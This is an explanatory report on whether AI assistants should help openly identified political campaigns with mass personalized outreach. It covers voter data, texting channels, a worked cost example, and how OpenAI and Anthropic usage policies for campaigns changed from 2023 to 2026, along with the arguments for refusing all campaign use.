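# Should AI assistants help openly identified political campaigns send personalized messages at scale?

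## How campaigns contact voters in bulk and what AI assistants add

Mass outreach means contacting thousands of voters or donors by email, text, phone or chat to win votes, money or volunteers. Candidates, parties and ballot-measure committees, which campaign for or against a question on the ballot, all do it. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can now do much of the writing, and some products built on such models also answer voters who write back. The companies disagree about whether to allow this. OpenAI forbids campaign messaging in quantity, while Anthropic has no general ban but forbids deception. The disagreement matters most for openly identified campaigns, which send messages under their own names, because hardly anyone defends the use of AI by campaigns that hide who they are.

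### The lists

Outreach starts from a list of people, and the most important list in American campaigns is the voter file, a database of registered voters. Its core comes from state registration forms, which collect a name, address and date of birth, and in many states also a phone number, email address, party, gender or race, according to the federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC). The file may show which elections a person voted in, but never whom they voted for.

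National voter files are fairly recent. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 directed each state to keep a single computerized list, and companies then merged the state lists and added data from credit bureaus, consumer-data firms and political organizations (Igielnik, Keeter et al., *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics*, 2018). Eight states give their official file free to anyone who qualifies, and thirty more charge at most $1,000, according to Ballotpedia's *Twenty-one states and D.C. have open availability of voter files* (2026). Many states limit who may request the file or how they may use it, but candidates and parties typically qualify. One reason for this openness is that it helps challengers compete with incumbents, who already have contact lists, as Protect Democracy's *Why is voter registration data public?* argues in defense of public access.

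The data that companies add is less reliable than the data that states record. Igielnik and colleagues checked five commercial files against what members of a survey panel said about themselves. The files had the right party for about two-thirds of people and the right race or ethnicity for 79%. Household income was missing or wrong 63% of the time. Phone numbers are also incomplete; one of the five companies told Pew Research Center that it had them for 72% of registered adults. Those figures are from 2018, and the files may have improved since. Even so, a campaign that writes to "renters" or "young parents" is often relying on a company's guesses about who belongs to those groups.

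Campaigns also gather their own data, which Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, judged more useful than any data campaigns buy. They wrote that the most useful information comes from what citizens do and what they tell the campaign directly. Analysts use it to score how likely each person is to vote, to support the candidate, and to change their mind if the campaign contacts them. This data includes the donor list, which records who has given, how much and when. Fundraisers treat the people on it as their best prospects.

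### The channels

A campaign contacts people for one of four purposes, and the purpose largely determines whom it contacts. Campaigns aim persuasion, the attempt to change whom someone supports, at undecided voters. They aim turnout messages at likely supporters who do not always vote. They turn first to past donors when raising money and to enthusiastic supporters when recruiting volunteers.

The older channels depend on people to make each contact. Canvassers knock on doors, and phone bank callers work through a list with a script. Campaigns have done this on an enormous scale. Enos and Fowler's *The Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout* drew on 400 million voter contacts from the 2012 presidential race. Both channels have weakened since. Landlines died out and people grew wary of opening the door to strangers, as Josh Justice, the head of the texting company Peerly, told NPR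 in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*. Justice sells texting as an alternative, but the decline of the landline is not in doubt.

Email costs almost nothing per message and accounts for a large share of fundraising. Texting came later. In August 2008 Barack Obama's campaign announced its vice-presidential pick by text to 2.9 million people. Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024) treats this as the arrival of the political text. The dominant form today is peer-to-peer texting, which Bernie Sanders's campaign popularized in 2016 on a platform called Hustle, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Rise of the Political Text Message* (2020). A broadcast text goes out at once to a large audience that has signed up for it. In peer-to-peer texting, a volunteer or staff member starts each conversation separately,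 from a list the campaign supplies, and can answer replies. ActBlue, a platform that sells fundraising and organizing tools, offers sample texts for getting out the vote, filling canvassing shifts and raising money in its guide *What is Peer-to-Peer Texting?*

Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules require a campaign to get a person's consent before texting their mobile phone with an autodialer, but not before texting them manually. Peer-to-peer platforms have a person send each text for this reason, though KPBS's *The new robocall* (2024) calls the result "effectively automated". Axios' *Why political text messages are flooding your phone* (2018) quotes a Florida man's complaint to the commission that one employee could easily send 30,000 texts an hour this way.

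Texts are also much cheaper than mail. KPBS put the cost of reaching likely voters across San Diego at $15,000 to $20,000 by text and $170,000 to $200,000 by mail. Washingtonian cites an estimate that Americans received 15 billion political texts in 2022, about 50 for every phone, and found that the messages nearly always ask for money.

### Four tasks for an assistant

Campaigns have long been able to send messages in bulk with software, but people still had to write them, sort the recipients and answer replies. An AI assistant can draft a message, adapt it into many versions, choose who gets which version, and converse with people who reply.

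The most ordinary use of AI assistants is drafting. One consultant interviewed by the AAPC Foundation (2025) described AI as a starting point for longer writing. Tech for Campaigns, which gives Democratic campaigns digital help, claims that AI cut its drafting time for fundraising appeals by a third in 2024, The American Prospect reported. A person still reads and edits the draft and decides what to do with it.

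Adapting a draft produces many versions of it. These can be segmented messages, each written for a whole group, such as renters or Spanish speakers, or individualized messages, each written for one person from data about that person. According to The American Prospect, the Republican firm Push Digital Group uses AI to generate hundreds of variants of an ad automatically.

After writing several versions of a message, a campaign must choose which one to send each voter on its list. Using personal data to make this choice is called microtargeting. Campaigns did it with statistical models for years before chatbots existed, but they needed an analyst. An assistant that can read a spreadsheet may do part of that analyst's job.

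A campaign chatbot is an AI system that holds conversations with voters on the campaign's behalf. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI starts replying once the voter answers.

Campaign professionals have adopted AI for some of these tasks faster than for others. In a March 2026 survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, nearly six in ten said they used AI daily (AAPC, 2026). A separate survey, described by Katie Harbath of the consulting firm Anchor Change, found that 87% of campaign professionals used it at least several times a week, mostly for internal work. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* gives the breakdown by task, with 59% using it to draft copy and only 23% for voter targeting. People who answer surveys about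 AI may well be more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues, so the gap between the tasks is probably more reliable than the totals.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* let an assistant help draft a speech that a person will deliver, but prohibit using it to produce campaign messages at scale, decide which voter should get which message, or run a public chatbot.

### An example with 30,000 phone numbers

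Suppose a candidate for a state legislature and one staff member run the whole campaign, and they have the phone numbers of 30,000 voters. Writing a single text for everybody takes ten minutes. Sending it takes an hour at the rate in the Florida complaint and costs $900 at three cents a message.

Now suppose they want the text to fit its readers better. They pick five issues, four languages and three age groups:

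5 × 4 × 3 = 60 versions, and 60 × 10 minutes = 10 hours.

That is a long day's work, and a determined campaign could do it without AI, provided that somebody in it writes four languages. A separate message for each voter is another matter, even at only two minutes apiece:

30,000 × 2 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 hours.

Two people working forty-hour weeks would need twelve and a half weeks and could do nothing else. No small campaign does this.

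An assistant removes most of that labor, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking messages in the same way. Reading 60 segmented versions at a minute each takes an hour. Reading 30,000 individualized messages at ten seconds each takes about 83 hours, so the two of them would probably read a sample and trust the rest. A promise that "a human reviews every message" is therefore much harder to keep for individualized messages than for segmented ones.

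Choosing which issue to write to a voter about can also go wrong. A campaign can often work out a voter's age from the registration record, but it is mostly guessing which of five issues she cares about unless she has told the campaign. If the guess is wrong, an assistant's fluent writing doesn't help much.

Campaigns can also use chatbots to answer the people who write back. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, did this, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that his 23,000 texts led to about 400 back-and-forth conversations, or 1.7%. At the same rate, the 30,000 texts would lead to about 520 conversations. If each took a person ten minutes, that would add another 87 hours of work, much of it likely soon after the texts go out, when two people could not keep up. There may also be more replies than conversations. Marty Santalucia of Vector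 Political, a firm that runs such chatbots for Democrats, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond, which here would mean 1,500 to 3,000 replies. Not all of these would become conversations, since the totals Santalucia gave CBS News, 35,000 conversations from more than 3 million texts, come to little over 1%.

The assistant saves only a day of work on the 60 versions, but it also lets a campaign of this size send hundreds of voters individualized messages and prompt answers, which it couldn't do before.

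### Open outreach and astroturfing

Campaigns could also use the same tools for astroturfing, which is passing off organized messaging as the spontaneous views of independent citizens. In open campaign outreach, the recipient knows who the true sender is. A text about rising rents is open outreach if it gives the candidate's name, but astroturfing if the campaign sends it under the name of an invented neighbor, even if everything it says about rents is true. The invented neighbor adds false evidence that ordinary people nearby already think this way.

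Researchers and companies distinguish open outreach from deception similarly. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a study of public attitudes, classes tailored emails and call scripts as outreach, and fake social media posts that appear to come from supporters as deception. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held", and separately forbids concealing who sponsors a political message. Researchers have studied open outreach less than deceptive outreach. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) observes that most earlier work on AI in elections looked at deepfakes and voter trust, and did not establish how candidates use AI to produce ordinary content at scale.

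A campaign can give its true name and still lie, misuse personal data, send far too many messages or bully people into donating. The best evidence of this predates AI assistants. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) examined more than 300,000 emails that over 3,000 campaigns and political organizations sent during the 2020 election cycle. Most of these senders were who they claimed to be, but the median active sender used sensational clickbait and similar pressure in 37% of its emails. In 5% it used deceptive tricks, such as formatting the "from" line so that the email looked like part of an ongoing conversation. Some senders also shared people's addresses with others, in breach of their own privacy policies.

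The test is also harder to apply than it sounds, because it depends on what the recipient knows, and she may not know who sent a text even if it includes a name. A woman in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day told NPR that "you really can't tell who they're coming from". A voter who does know which campaign is texting her may still not know whether a person or a machine is typing. Sender disclosure means telling the recipient which campaign is behind a message, and AI disclosure means telling her that a machine wrote it or is answering. A campaign can easily provide sender disclosure without AI disclosure.

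### From developer to voter

Few campaigns build these systems themselves. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model and sells access to it. A vendor uses such a model to build a tool for contacting voters, which it sells to campaigns. Sometimes another firm works between the vendor and the campaign. CBS News reports that Convos.ai, a texting vendor, deals directly with some campaigns and reaches others through firms like Vector, which shape the chatbot's behavior for the client.

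A campaign that uses a vendor's product may never have read the AI developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. The campaign is still subject to that policy, because each contract between the developer and the campaign passes the rules on. Anthropic's policy expressly covers businesses that build on Claude, customers who reach it through a cloud provider or reseller, and the end users of their products. The terms that Anthropic (2024) set for access through Google's cloud required the customer to make reasonable efforts to keep its own customers within the policy. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes the customer responsible for everything end users do through its application and forbids the customer to let them break OpenAI's policies. A vendor cannot give a campaign permission that the vendor itself lacks, so if OpenAI's rules bar a campaign from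 mass-producing texts in ChatGPT, they also bar a vendor from selling it a product that does so on OpenAI's models.

A developer can enforce its rules by cutting off access to its model. Under the same agreement, if an end user breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the vendor to suspend that user's account, and can suspend it directly if the vendor is slow. If the vendor breaks the rules, OpenAI can suspend the vendor, and the agreement requires only reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow. Suspending a vendor could also affect campaigns that had broken no rule. Convos told NPR that it hoped to work with over 100 campaigns in 2026, and if a vendor of that size lost its model in October, all of its campaigns would be left without a chatbot.

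## What AI companies have allowed campaigns to do, 2023 to 2026

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly the same rule prohibiting political campaigning. Their policies diverged only in 2025 and 2026. Other developers have published much less about what campaigns may do with their models.

### OpenAI

Futurism, a technology news site, reported in 2023 that OpenAI's usage policies, last updated that March, prohibited using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has no entry for that month, so it is probably incomplete. Its closest entry, from February 15, 2023, announces more specific guidance on industries that OpenAI considered high-risk.

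OpenAI repeated the ban for the 2024 elections. In its election post, quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, the company wrote, "we don't allow people to build applications for political campaigning and lobbying." OpenAI presented the rule as temporary, until it knew more about personalized persuasion. In slides for the California Senate, it also listed campaigning and lobbying among the things its policy stops people from building "on top of our technology". Taken literally, a rule about building products applies more clearly to a vendor than to a press secretary who asks ChatGPT for a fundraising email. By October 3, 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* clearly covered both, ruling out "any use for" political campaigning in the same line as lobbying, election interference and "demobilization activities", meaning efforts to keep people from voting.

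That line doesn't define campaigning, and the version in force since November 20, 2026 has the same wording. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, pointed out in June that OpenAI objected only to scaled campaign messaging in its election statement and seemed open to other campaign work, while its formal policy still banned all campaigning. OpenAI reconciles the two in its help article on campaigning, which defines the banned activity as generating or distributing scaled campaign messaging. The term covers writing, audio and images that advocate for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and the advocacy may be "direct or implied". A campaign may do anything outside that definition unless another rule forbids it.

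According to the help article, campaigns may use OpenAI's models for tasks such as staff memos, briefings, event logistics, summaries of polls and public records, coding, compliance and cybersecurity. They may also use them to brainstorm slogans and analyze data for budgets or policy. The permission for speeches also covers scripts and talking points if a person delivers them.

OpenAI's list of forbidden uses includes campaign emails, texts, direct messages, robocalls, push notifications, and social media posts and comments. OpenAI also forbids segmented and individualized messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". Users may not have a model choose recipients or run a public chatbot, or connect its messages to another company's sending tool. These rules apply to every user, including supporters with no role in the campaign.

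Whether ChatGPT may help therefore depends more on how the words reach voters than on what they say. It may help write a script that volunteers read to 5,000 voters over the phone, but not a text message that sends the same sentences to as many people.

Some ordinary campaign tasks are harder to place:

- **A single email to the whole list.** OpenAI's definition depends on scale, and one draft is not many drafts. But the definition covers distribution as well as generation, and the list of forbidden examples names campaign emails without any minimum number of versions. An email for 30,000 people is probably out, even though OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lets campaigns use its tools for "everyday writing".
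- **Translation.** The same statement allows "translation work". The help article tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that "creates or adapts scaled messaging content". Translating a staff memo into Spanish is clearly fine, while translating a mass text looks like adaptation.
- **Scoring voters.** Campaigns may analyze data, but OpenAI's general policy forbids classifying individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, including "profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes". A count of renters in each district seems safe. A score for how likely each named voter is to support the candidate probably isn't.
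- **Turnout reminders.** A civic group's reminder that names no candidate, party or measure falls outside the definition. When a campaign sends the same reminder only to its likely supporters, OpenAI could treat it as implied advocacy.

On October 20, 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, OpenAI restated the ban and specified that it includes images and video. It also said it would keep refusing political ads on its platform, which is a separate rule for the paid advertising it had introduced in some of its consumer products earlier that year. OpenAI had first announced this refusal only for "this cycle", but the October update gives no end date.

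The policy that took effect in November also lets OpenAI grant exceptions to particular partners, case by case. The only example it gives is national security, law enforcement and intelligence work, and it doesn't mention exceptions for campaigns.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's rules have changed more. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (May 2024) announced clearer definitions of campaigning and lobbying, and said the company had "consistently prohibited" both. The new text took effect on June 6, 2024, under the heading "Do Not Create Political Campaigns or Interfere in Elections". In it, Anthropic told users not to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", and counted requests for votes, money or public support as promotion.

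This rule was stricter than OpenAI's current one. It applied at any scale and had no exception for words that a person would speak, so it prohibited both a stump speech and an email asking one donor for $50. The words "issue or position" extended it well beyond elections, for example to an opinion article on zoning. Anthropic repeated the ban in *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), published four weeks before the presidential election.

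The first loosening came a year later, when Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced the general ban with narrower prohibitions on uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or "involve voter and campaign targeting". The update was published on August 15, 2025, and took effect on September 15. Anthropic said the old rule had got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new targeting rule barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as quoted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026).

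A campaign could now ask Claude for a speech or a policy paper. Individualized messages were still forbidden, and segmented ones may have been too, because campaigns usually use data about each person to sort people into segments. Even a uniform mass text asking for votes was risky. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026), a comparison of company rules by two Princeton researchers, listed automated campaign messaging and vote solicitation among the uses Anthropic prohibited.

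They published that comparison on October 8, 2026, the same day Anthropic announced the rules that would make it out of date. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as clarifications. For campaigns, the changes went beyond clarification, because the new rules no longer prohibited personalized targeting or asking for votes or contributions. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* gives voter information in several languages as an example of work the new rules permit.

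Some coverage was misleading on this point. Shanklin (2026), *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, ran under a summary line about a tighter election policy ahead of the midterms. Anthropic did spell out its rules on deception more fully, but it loosened the policy for openly identified campaigns. The new text took effect on November 12, nine days after the midterms, so the ban on personalized targeting was in force for the whole 2026 campaign. No American general election has yet taken place under the new rules.

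### What Anthropic still forbids

Anthropic now says its rules do not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". Campaigns must follow the same rules as other customers, and several of those rules affect mass outreach.

Anthropic prohibits automated calls or messages to voters at scale "that conceal their artificial origin". A text that opens with "Hi, it's Dana, I'm volunteering for the campaign" breaks this rule if Dana isn't a real person. The rule is less clear for an email that Claude wrote and the candidate signed. Readers already assume that staff write such emails, and the policy doesn't specify whether omitting an AI disclosure counts as concealment.

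There is no such doubt about chatbots. Any chatbot or agent that talks directly with the public must tell people it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A text message thread has no interface of its own where the notice could appear. Usually a person sends the first text and the AI answers replies, so the disclosure would have to come in the AI's first message.

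**False claims.** Anthropic's policy bars "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", including claims about candidates, parties, policies and voting procedures. The word "misleading" could cover a lot of normal campaigning, such as attacking an opponent's vote without mentioning what else was in the bill. Anthropic doesn't explain how misleading a message must be to break the rule.

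The rule against impersonation prohibits campaigns from inventing endorsements or sending content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, campaign, election authority or news outlet. It would prohibit a fundraising email made to look like a notice from the county election office. A campaign may still write in its own candidate's name with permission.

Under Anthropic's policy, users may not "promote or facilitate the generation or distribution of spam", but the policy doesn't define spam. If spam means any unsolicited bulk message, the rule covers most political texting and withdraws much of the permission Anthropic gave in November. The rule hardly affects an honest campaign if spam means fraudulent or illegal bulk mail. The 2024 policy had the same rule, but it mattered less to campaigns because the general ban already covered them.

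**Personal data.** Anthropic's privacy rules are looser than they first appear. They forbid breaking privacy law and misusing private information such as non-public contact details, but a campaign normally gets its voter file legally. Another clause restricts combining data from several sources into profiles of individuals. It applies only if the profiles are for sale, licensing or disclosure to third parties without those people's consent and also serve another use the policy prohibits. The clause doesn't cover a campaign that adds purchased income estimates to its own voter file.

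Two clauses in the section on surveillance come closer. One forbids targeting or tracking people without their consent by monitoring their "online activities, communications, or associations", including through data collected earlier. A campaign that had Claude read voters' social media posts to decide what to send them could well break that rule. The other forbids scoring individuals on their trustworthiness or "social behavior" without notice or consent. Anthropic doesn't say whether voting in past elections counts as social behavior. If it does, the turnout scores that campaigns have used for years would need notice or consent.

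Anthropic bars products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". An ordinary clickbait subject line probably doesn't impair decision-making enough to break this rule. Anthropic also bars abusive practices that exploit people because of their age or disability. That rule may matter more for fundraising, since it could apply to appeals designed to confuse elderly donors.

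Anthropic's policy doesn't require anyone to read campaign messages before they go out. Anthropic requires review by a qualified person for what it calls high-risk recommendations, in fields such as medicine, credit and employment, and campaign messages aren't on the list. The previous version also required human review and AI disclosure for automatically published media content, as Rijo notes, but that category is gone. A campaign can therefore use Claude to write 30,000 individualized texts and send them unread, as long as they are honest and follow the policy's other rules. OpenAI would forbid the same texts even if campaign staff had read every one.

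Anthropic has also lowered its threshold for acting against customers. Under the 2025 text, it could suspend an account if it learned of a violation. Now it needs only to "suspect that you may have violated" the policy, although it has added warnings as a milder response. Because "spam" and "misleading" are open to interpretation, campaigns will depend heavily on how Anthropic's staff read them.

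In October 2024, Anthropic's rules would have barred the small campaign with 30,000 phone numbers from using Claude to write even one text asking for votes. In October 2025, the campaign could have used Claude to help with a speech, but not to tailor messages to each voter. Since November 12, 2026, it has been able to do both, and to let Claude answer voters' replies if Claude says that it is an AI. OpenAI still allows it help only with the speech and behind-the-scenes work.

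### Other developers

Few other companies have a published rule on campaigns' own messages. The AI search engine Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, according to Bernard. The image generator Midjourney forbids images "for political campaigns" or meant to influence an election, as quoted in *OpenAI Usage Policies*, from the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Bernard also lists the French developer Mistral among companies with election-specific policies but doesn't describe its terms.

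Google's rules mostly concern advertising. Prem and Kshirsagar report that advertisers must disclose realistic synthetic content, and must pass verification before running election ads in the United States. Neither they nor Bernard lists a Google rule on whether a campaign may use Gemini to write its emails.

In 2023 Meta barred political advertisers from using its generative AI ad tools. The ban covered ads on Meta's platforms, so it didn't affect emails or texts that campaigns wrote with other tools. The two 2026 comparisons don't mention the ban, and it's unclear whether it still applies. Meta has published no election policy for its assistant, Meta AI. The acceptable use policy for Llama, its family of downloadable models, forbids the "creation or promotion of disinformation" but not honest campaigning.

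Microsoft set up a "Campaign Success Team" in 2023 to help political campaigns deal with AI. It has no separate election policy for its Copilot assistant, and xAI hasn't published one for Grok. The social network X, where Grok operates, has had an election integrity policy since September 2025, but Prem and Kshirsagar couldn't tell whether it covers what Grok writes.

The table shows how each company's rules apply to openly identified campaigns. If an entry is based on the 2026 comparisons, its date is the date of the comparison.

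| Company | Date | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | Prohibits political campaigning and lobbying |
| OpenAI | 2024 elections | Prohibits building applications for campaigning and lobbying |
| OpenAI | By October 3, 2025 | Prohibits "any use for" political campaigning, without defining it |
| OpenAI | 2026, restated October 20 | Prohibits scaled campaign messaging, choosing recipients and public chatbots, even with human review; allows internal work and help with speeches; refuses political ads |
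| Anthropic | June 6, 2024 | Prohibits promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, and soliciting votes or contributions |
| Anthropic | September 15, 2025 | Ends the general ban; prohibits deception and personalized targeting based on individual data |
| Anthropic | November 12, 2026 | Ends the ban on personalized targeting; prohibits concealed automation, false claims, impersonation, spam, privacy violations and manipulation; requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI |
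| Google | October 2026 | Requires ad verification and disclosure of realistic synthetic content in ads; no known rule on campaign emails or texts |
| Meta | 2023 | Bars political advertisers from its generative ad tools |
| Meta | June 2026 | Has no election policy for Meta AI; prohibits disinformation made with Llama |
| Microsoft | October 2026 | Has no separate election policy for Copilot |
| Midjourney | Undated | Prohibits images for political campaigns |
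| Perplexity | June 2026 | Prohibits use for political campaigns |
| Mistral | June 2026 | Has a policy on elections |
| xAI | October 2026 | Has no published election policy for Grok |

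## The case for refusing all campaign outreach

OpenAI explains its ban in a few sentences, which mostly argue that society needs time to adapt to AI. Four other arguments support a ban: honest messages can do harm when sent in bulk, a developer can't check a campaign's honesty, a company should stay out of partisan contests, and voters never agreed to receive an assistant's output. The first two depend mainly on measurable facts, while the last two mainly concern a company's proper role, which measurement can't settle. OpenAI's argument about time raises both a factual question, whether society is adapting to AI, and a question about a company's role, whether it should make campaigns wait for society to adapt.

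### Time to adapt

OpenAI wrote that its limits are meant to give "the public, civil society, and governments more time to adapt to AI." In its 2026 election statement, it added that the ban would continue while these groups, campaigns and companies "develop norms for AI use in politics". The case for waiting is that nobody can rerun an election if the tools turn out to do harm, while a campaign without an assistant can still write its own emails. Anthropic once took a similar view, defending its own ban in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) as "a cautious approach" to systems that were still "relatively new".

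But OpenAI has not said what would lead it to end its ban, which dates from March 2023 and has now lasted through two national elections. Its reason for the ban has also changed. In 2024 OpenAI was waiting to learn more about personalized persuasion, which research could measure. Now it is waiting for society to adapt, which is harder to define, and for norms it doesn't specify. Anthropic started from the same caution and has since dropped its ban in two steps.

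Defenders of the ban can reply that the norms are unsettled. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes Washington Post reporting in which Katie Harbath of Anchor Change described Democrats still arguing over whether to use AI because Republicans do. More than 30 states limit deepfakes in campaigns, but those laws barely apply to honest outreach.

But a ban meant to last until norms develop may also slow their development. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told the Post that campaigns use AI to write emails and ads, but "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI.'" Voters can't form a view of a practice that campaigns hide from them. The Post attributed this secrecy mainly to voters' distrust of AI, so the ban is probably a small part of the cause. OpenAI could meet most of the objection by naming something that would make it review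 the rule, such as a disclosure law or a particular research finding.

### Honest messages in bulk

One truthful text about rents does a voter little harm, but dozens in a week may bury the messages she wanted to read, and no single campaign can fix this by sending fewer. Harbath told the Post that it "can be a huge disadvantage" for a campaign not to use AI in material for voters. She compared AI to negative ads, which voters say they dislike but politicians keep running because they work.

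Rival campaigns can push each other into sending more messages. Suppose two candidates text the same voter, and each gets a share of her attention equal to their share of the texts. At three texts each, they split her attention evenly. If one candidate sends six, that candidate's share rises to 6 ÷ 9, or about 67%. The other then has good reason to send six too, which returns both to 50%. The voter now gets twelve texts instead of six, and neither candidate is better off than if both had been limited to three.

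Real voters don't divide their attention so neatly, and a limit works only if it binds both sides. The bigger problem for this argument is that campaigns were flooding voters with messages before they had AI assistants. Almost all of the estimated 15 billion political texts sent in 2022 came before ChatGPT's release that November. The work of writing a single mass text never limited how many copies campaigns sent, so losing an assistant would hardly change the number.

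The labor of writing individualized messages, by contrast, did limit how many a campaign could send, and an assistant saves that labor. Recipients may not be able to filter out the extra messages, either. Cornell researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by people and some by AI, to over 7,000 state legislators, who were "only slightly less likely" to answer the automated ones, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company’s pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*. Ordinary voters would probably do no better at telling them apart, since legislators have staff and a professional interest in knowing who is writing to them.

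The argument from scale therefore supports limiting individualized messages and chatbots better than it supports limiting a single email to a whole list. OpenAI's rule probably forbids that kind of email too.

### What a developer can see

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a text accusing a candidate of voting to cut bus service. The developer usually can't tell from the request and the draft whether the vote took place, whether the user works for the campaign they name, whether the recipients agreed to get texts, or what staff will change before sending. Anthropic's current rules depend on several of these facts. For example, a message may hide that AI wrote it only because someone deleted the disclosure after Claude finished the draft.

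To apply OpenAI's rule, its staff need to know only whether the text is campaign advocacy and whether there is a lot of it, and software can estimate both. In 2023 OpenAI told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of material about campaigns or lobbying. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that ChatGPT now has about a billion users. Scores of people were working on OpenAI's election center in the fall of 2026, and a team of that size can't investigate every campaign that asks for help.

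Because OpenAI's rule applies to everyone, the company doesn't have to work out whether a user is a campaign manager or an enthusiastic supporter. But it still has to distinguish campaign advocacy from journalism, civic information and ordinary political opinion, and the results so far have been uneven.

An early case involved FiscalNote, a company that sells data and software to lobbyists. In 2023 it advertised that it would use ChatGPT to serve the "lobbying and advocacy industry". After OpenAI objected, FiscalNote replaced that language with a note limiting the use to "grassroots advocacy campaigns". OpenAI did not object to another FiscalNote product, which used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on their emails. Yet an email asking a senator to support a bill can read the same whether a trade association or a neighborhood group is behind it.

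The Post's tests in 2026 found that ChatGPT was inconsistent in simpler cases. It wrote a donation email for a named candidate, then refused an identical request later the same day. In late July and early August, it also wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers, then refused the same request about a month later, though that change is easier to explain because OpenAI may have tightened its enforcement in between. Wilson objected to the rule itself. He saw no sense in letting a campaign use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting that policy.

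In December 2026 OpenAI closed the account of Real America's Voice, a conservative television network, for "Election Interference". It then restored the account, called the closure a mistake and apologized, according to RedState's *So It Begins* (2026). The network said it used ChatGPT for script research, graphics and coding. RedState, a partisan outlet, suggested political censorship but offered no evidence of what triggered the closure. The case is also limited as evidence about campaigning, which is covered by a separate prohibition from election interference. Still, it shows that a company enforcing election rules can mistake a news organization for an offender.

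Broad rules can also block work that almost everyone supports. Shanklin noted that Anthropic's former ban on personalized targeting might have blocked translated voter guides and ballot-cure notices, which tell people how to fix problems with ballots they have already cast.

Defenders can answer that a rule against deception would produce worse mistakes, because the company would have to judge whether a candidate's claims are misleading. Anthropic evidently thinks it can do this. It enforces its election rules with automated classifiers, according to its *Election safeguards update*, and in 2024 it said that careful human review accompanied suspensions. Choosing between the two rules on this ground would require knowing how often each blocks honest users and how often it misses dishonest ones. The Post ran only a few tests, but they weaken the claim that a simple rule is easy to apply.

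### Staying out of partisan contests

A company that serves campaigns will sometimes have to tell one candidate that a message is misleading while helping the opponent. If it refuses all campaigns, it avoids that decision and can't be accused of helping only one side. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company's rules apply to everyone, according to Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ seçim kampanyalarının içinde*, a Turkish summary of the Post's reporting.

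AI companies also have practical reasons for caution. Conservatives already accuse them of building biased models, and Bernard pointed out that even neutral help with elections can be risky. In 2020, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave money for election infrastructure without favoring either party, and Donald Trump later threatened Zuckerberg with jail over it.

But a ban that treats all campaigns equally can still affect some more than others. Ekonomim reported that Republicans were ahead of Democrats in using AI for campaigns, so a ban that everyone obeyed might hurt Republicans more now, or it might keep Democrats from catching up. It would also hurt a campaign with a single staff member more than one that can pay writers. Defenders can reply that selling to everyone would have unequal effects too, and that a company has much more control over how it treats its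 customers than over who wins. Whether equal treatment is enough depends on what the company's role should be, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about that.

### The companies' own political money

AI companies and their executives spent heavily on politics in 2026, which makes it harder for them to present themselves as uninvolved. Two rival networks that disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI drew most of the attention.

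Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It favors light federal regulation of AI over state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million, which OpenAI says was a personal donation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and the firm's two founders gave a combined $50 million, as Reuters reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), although OpenAI stresses that it is independent of the group.

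The Brockmans later backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

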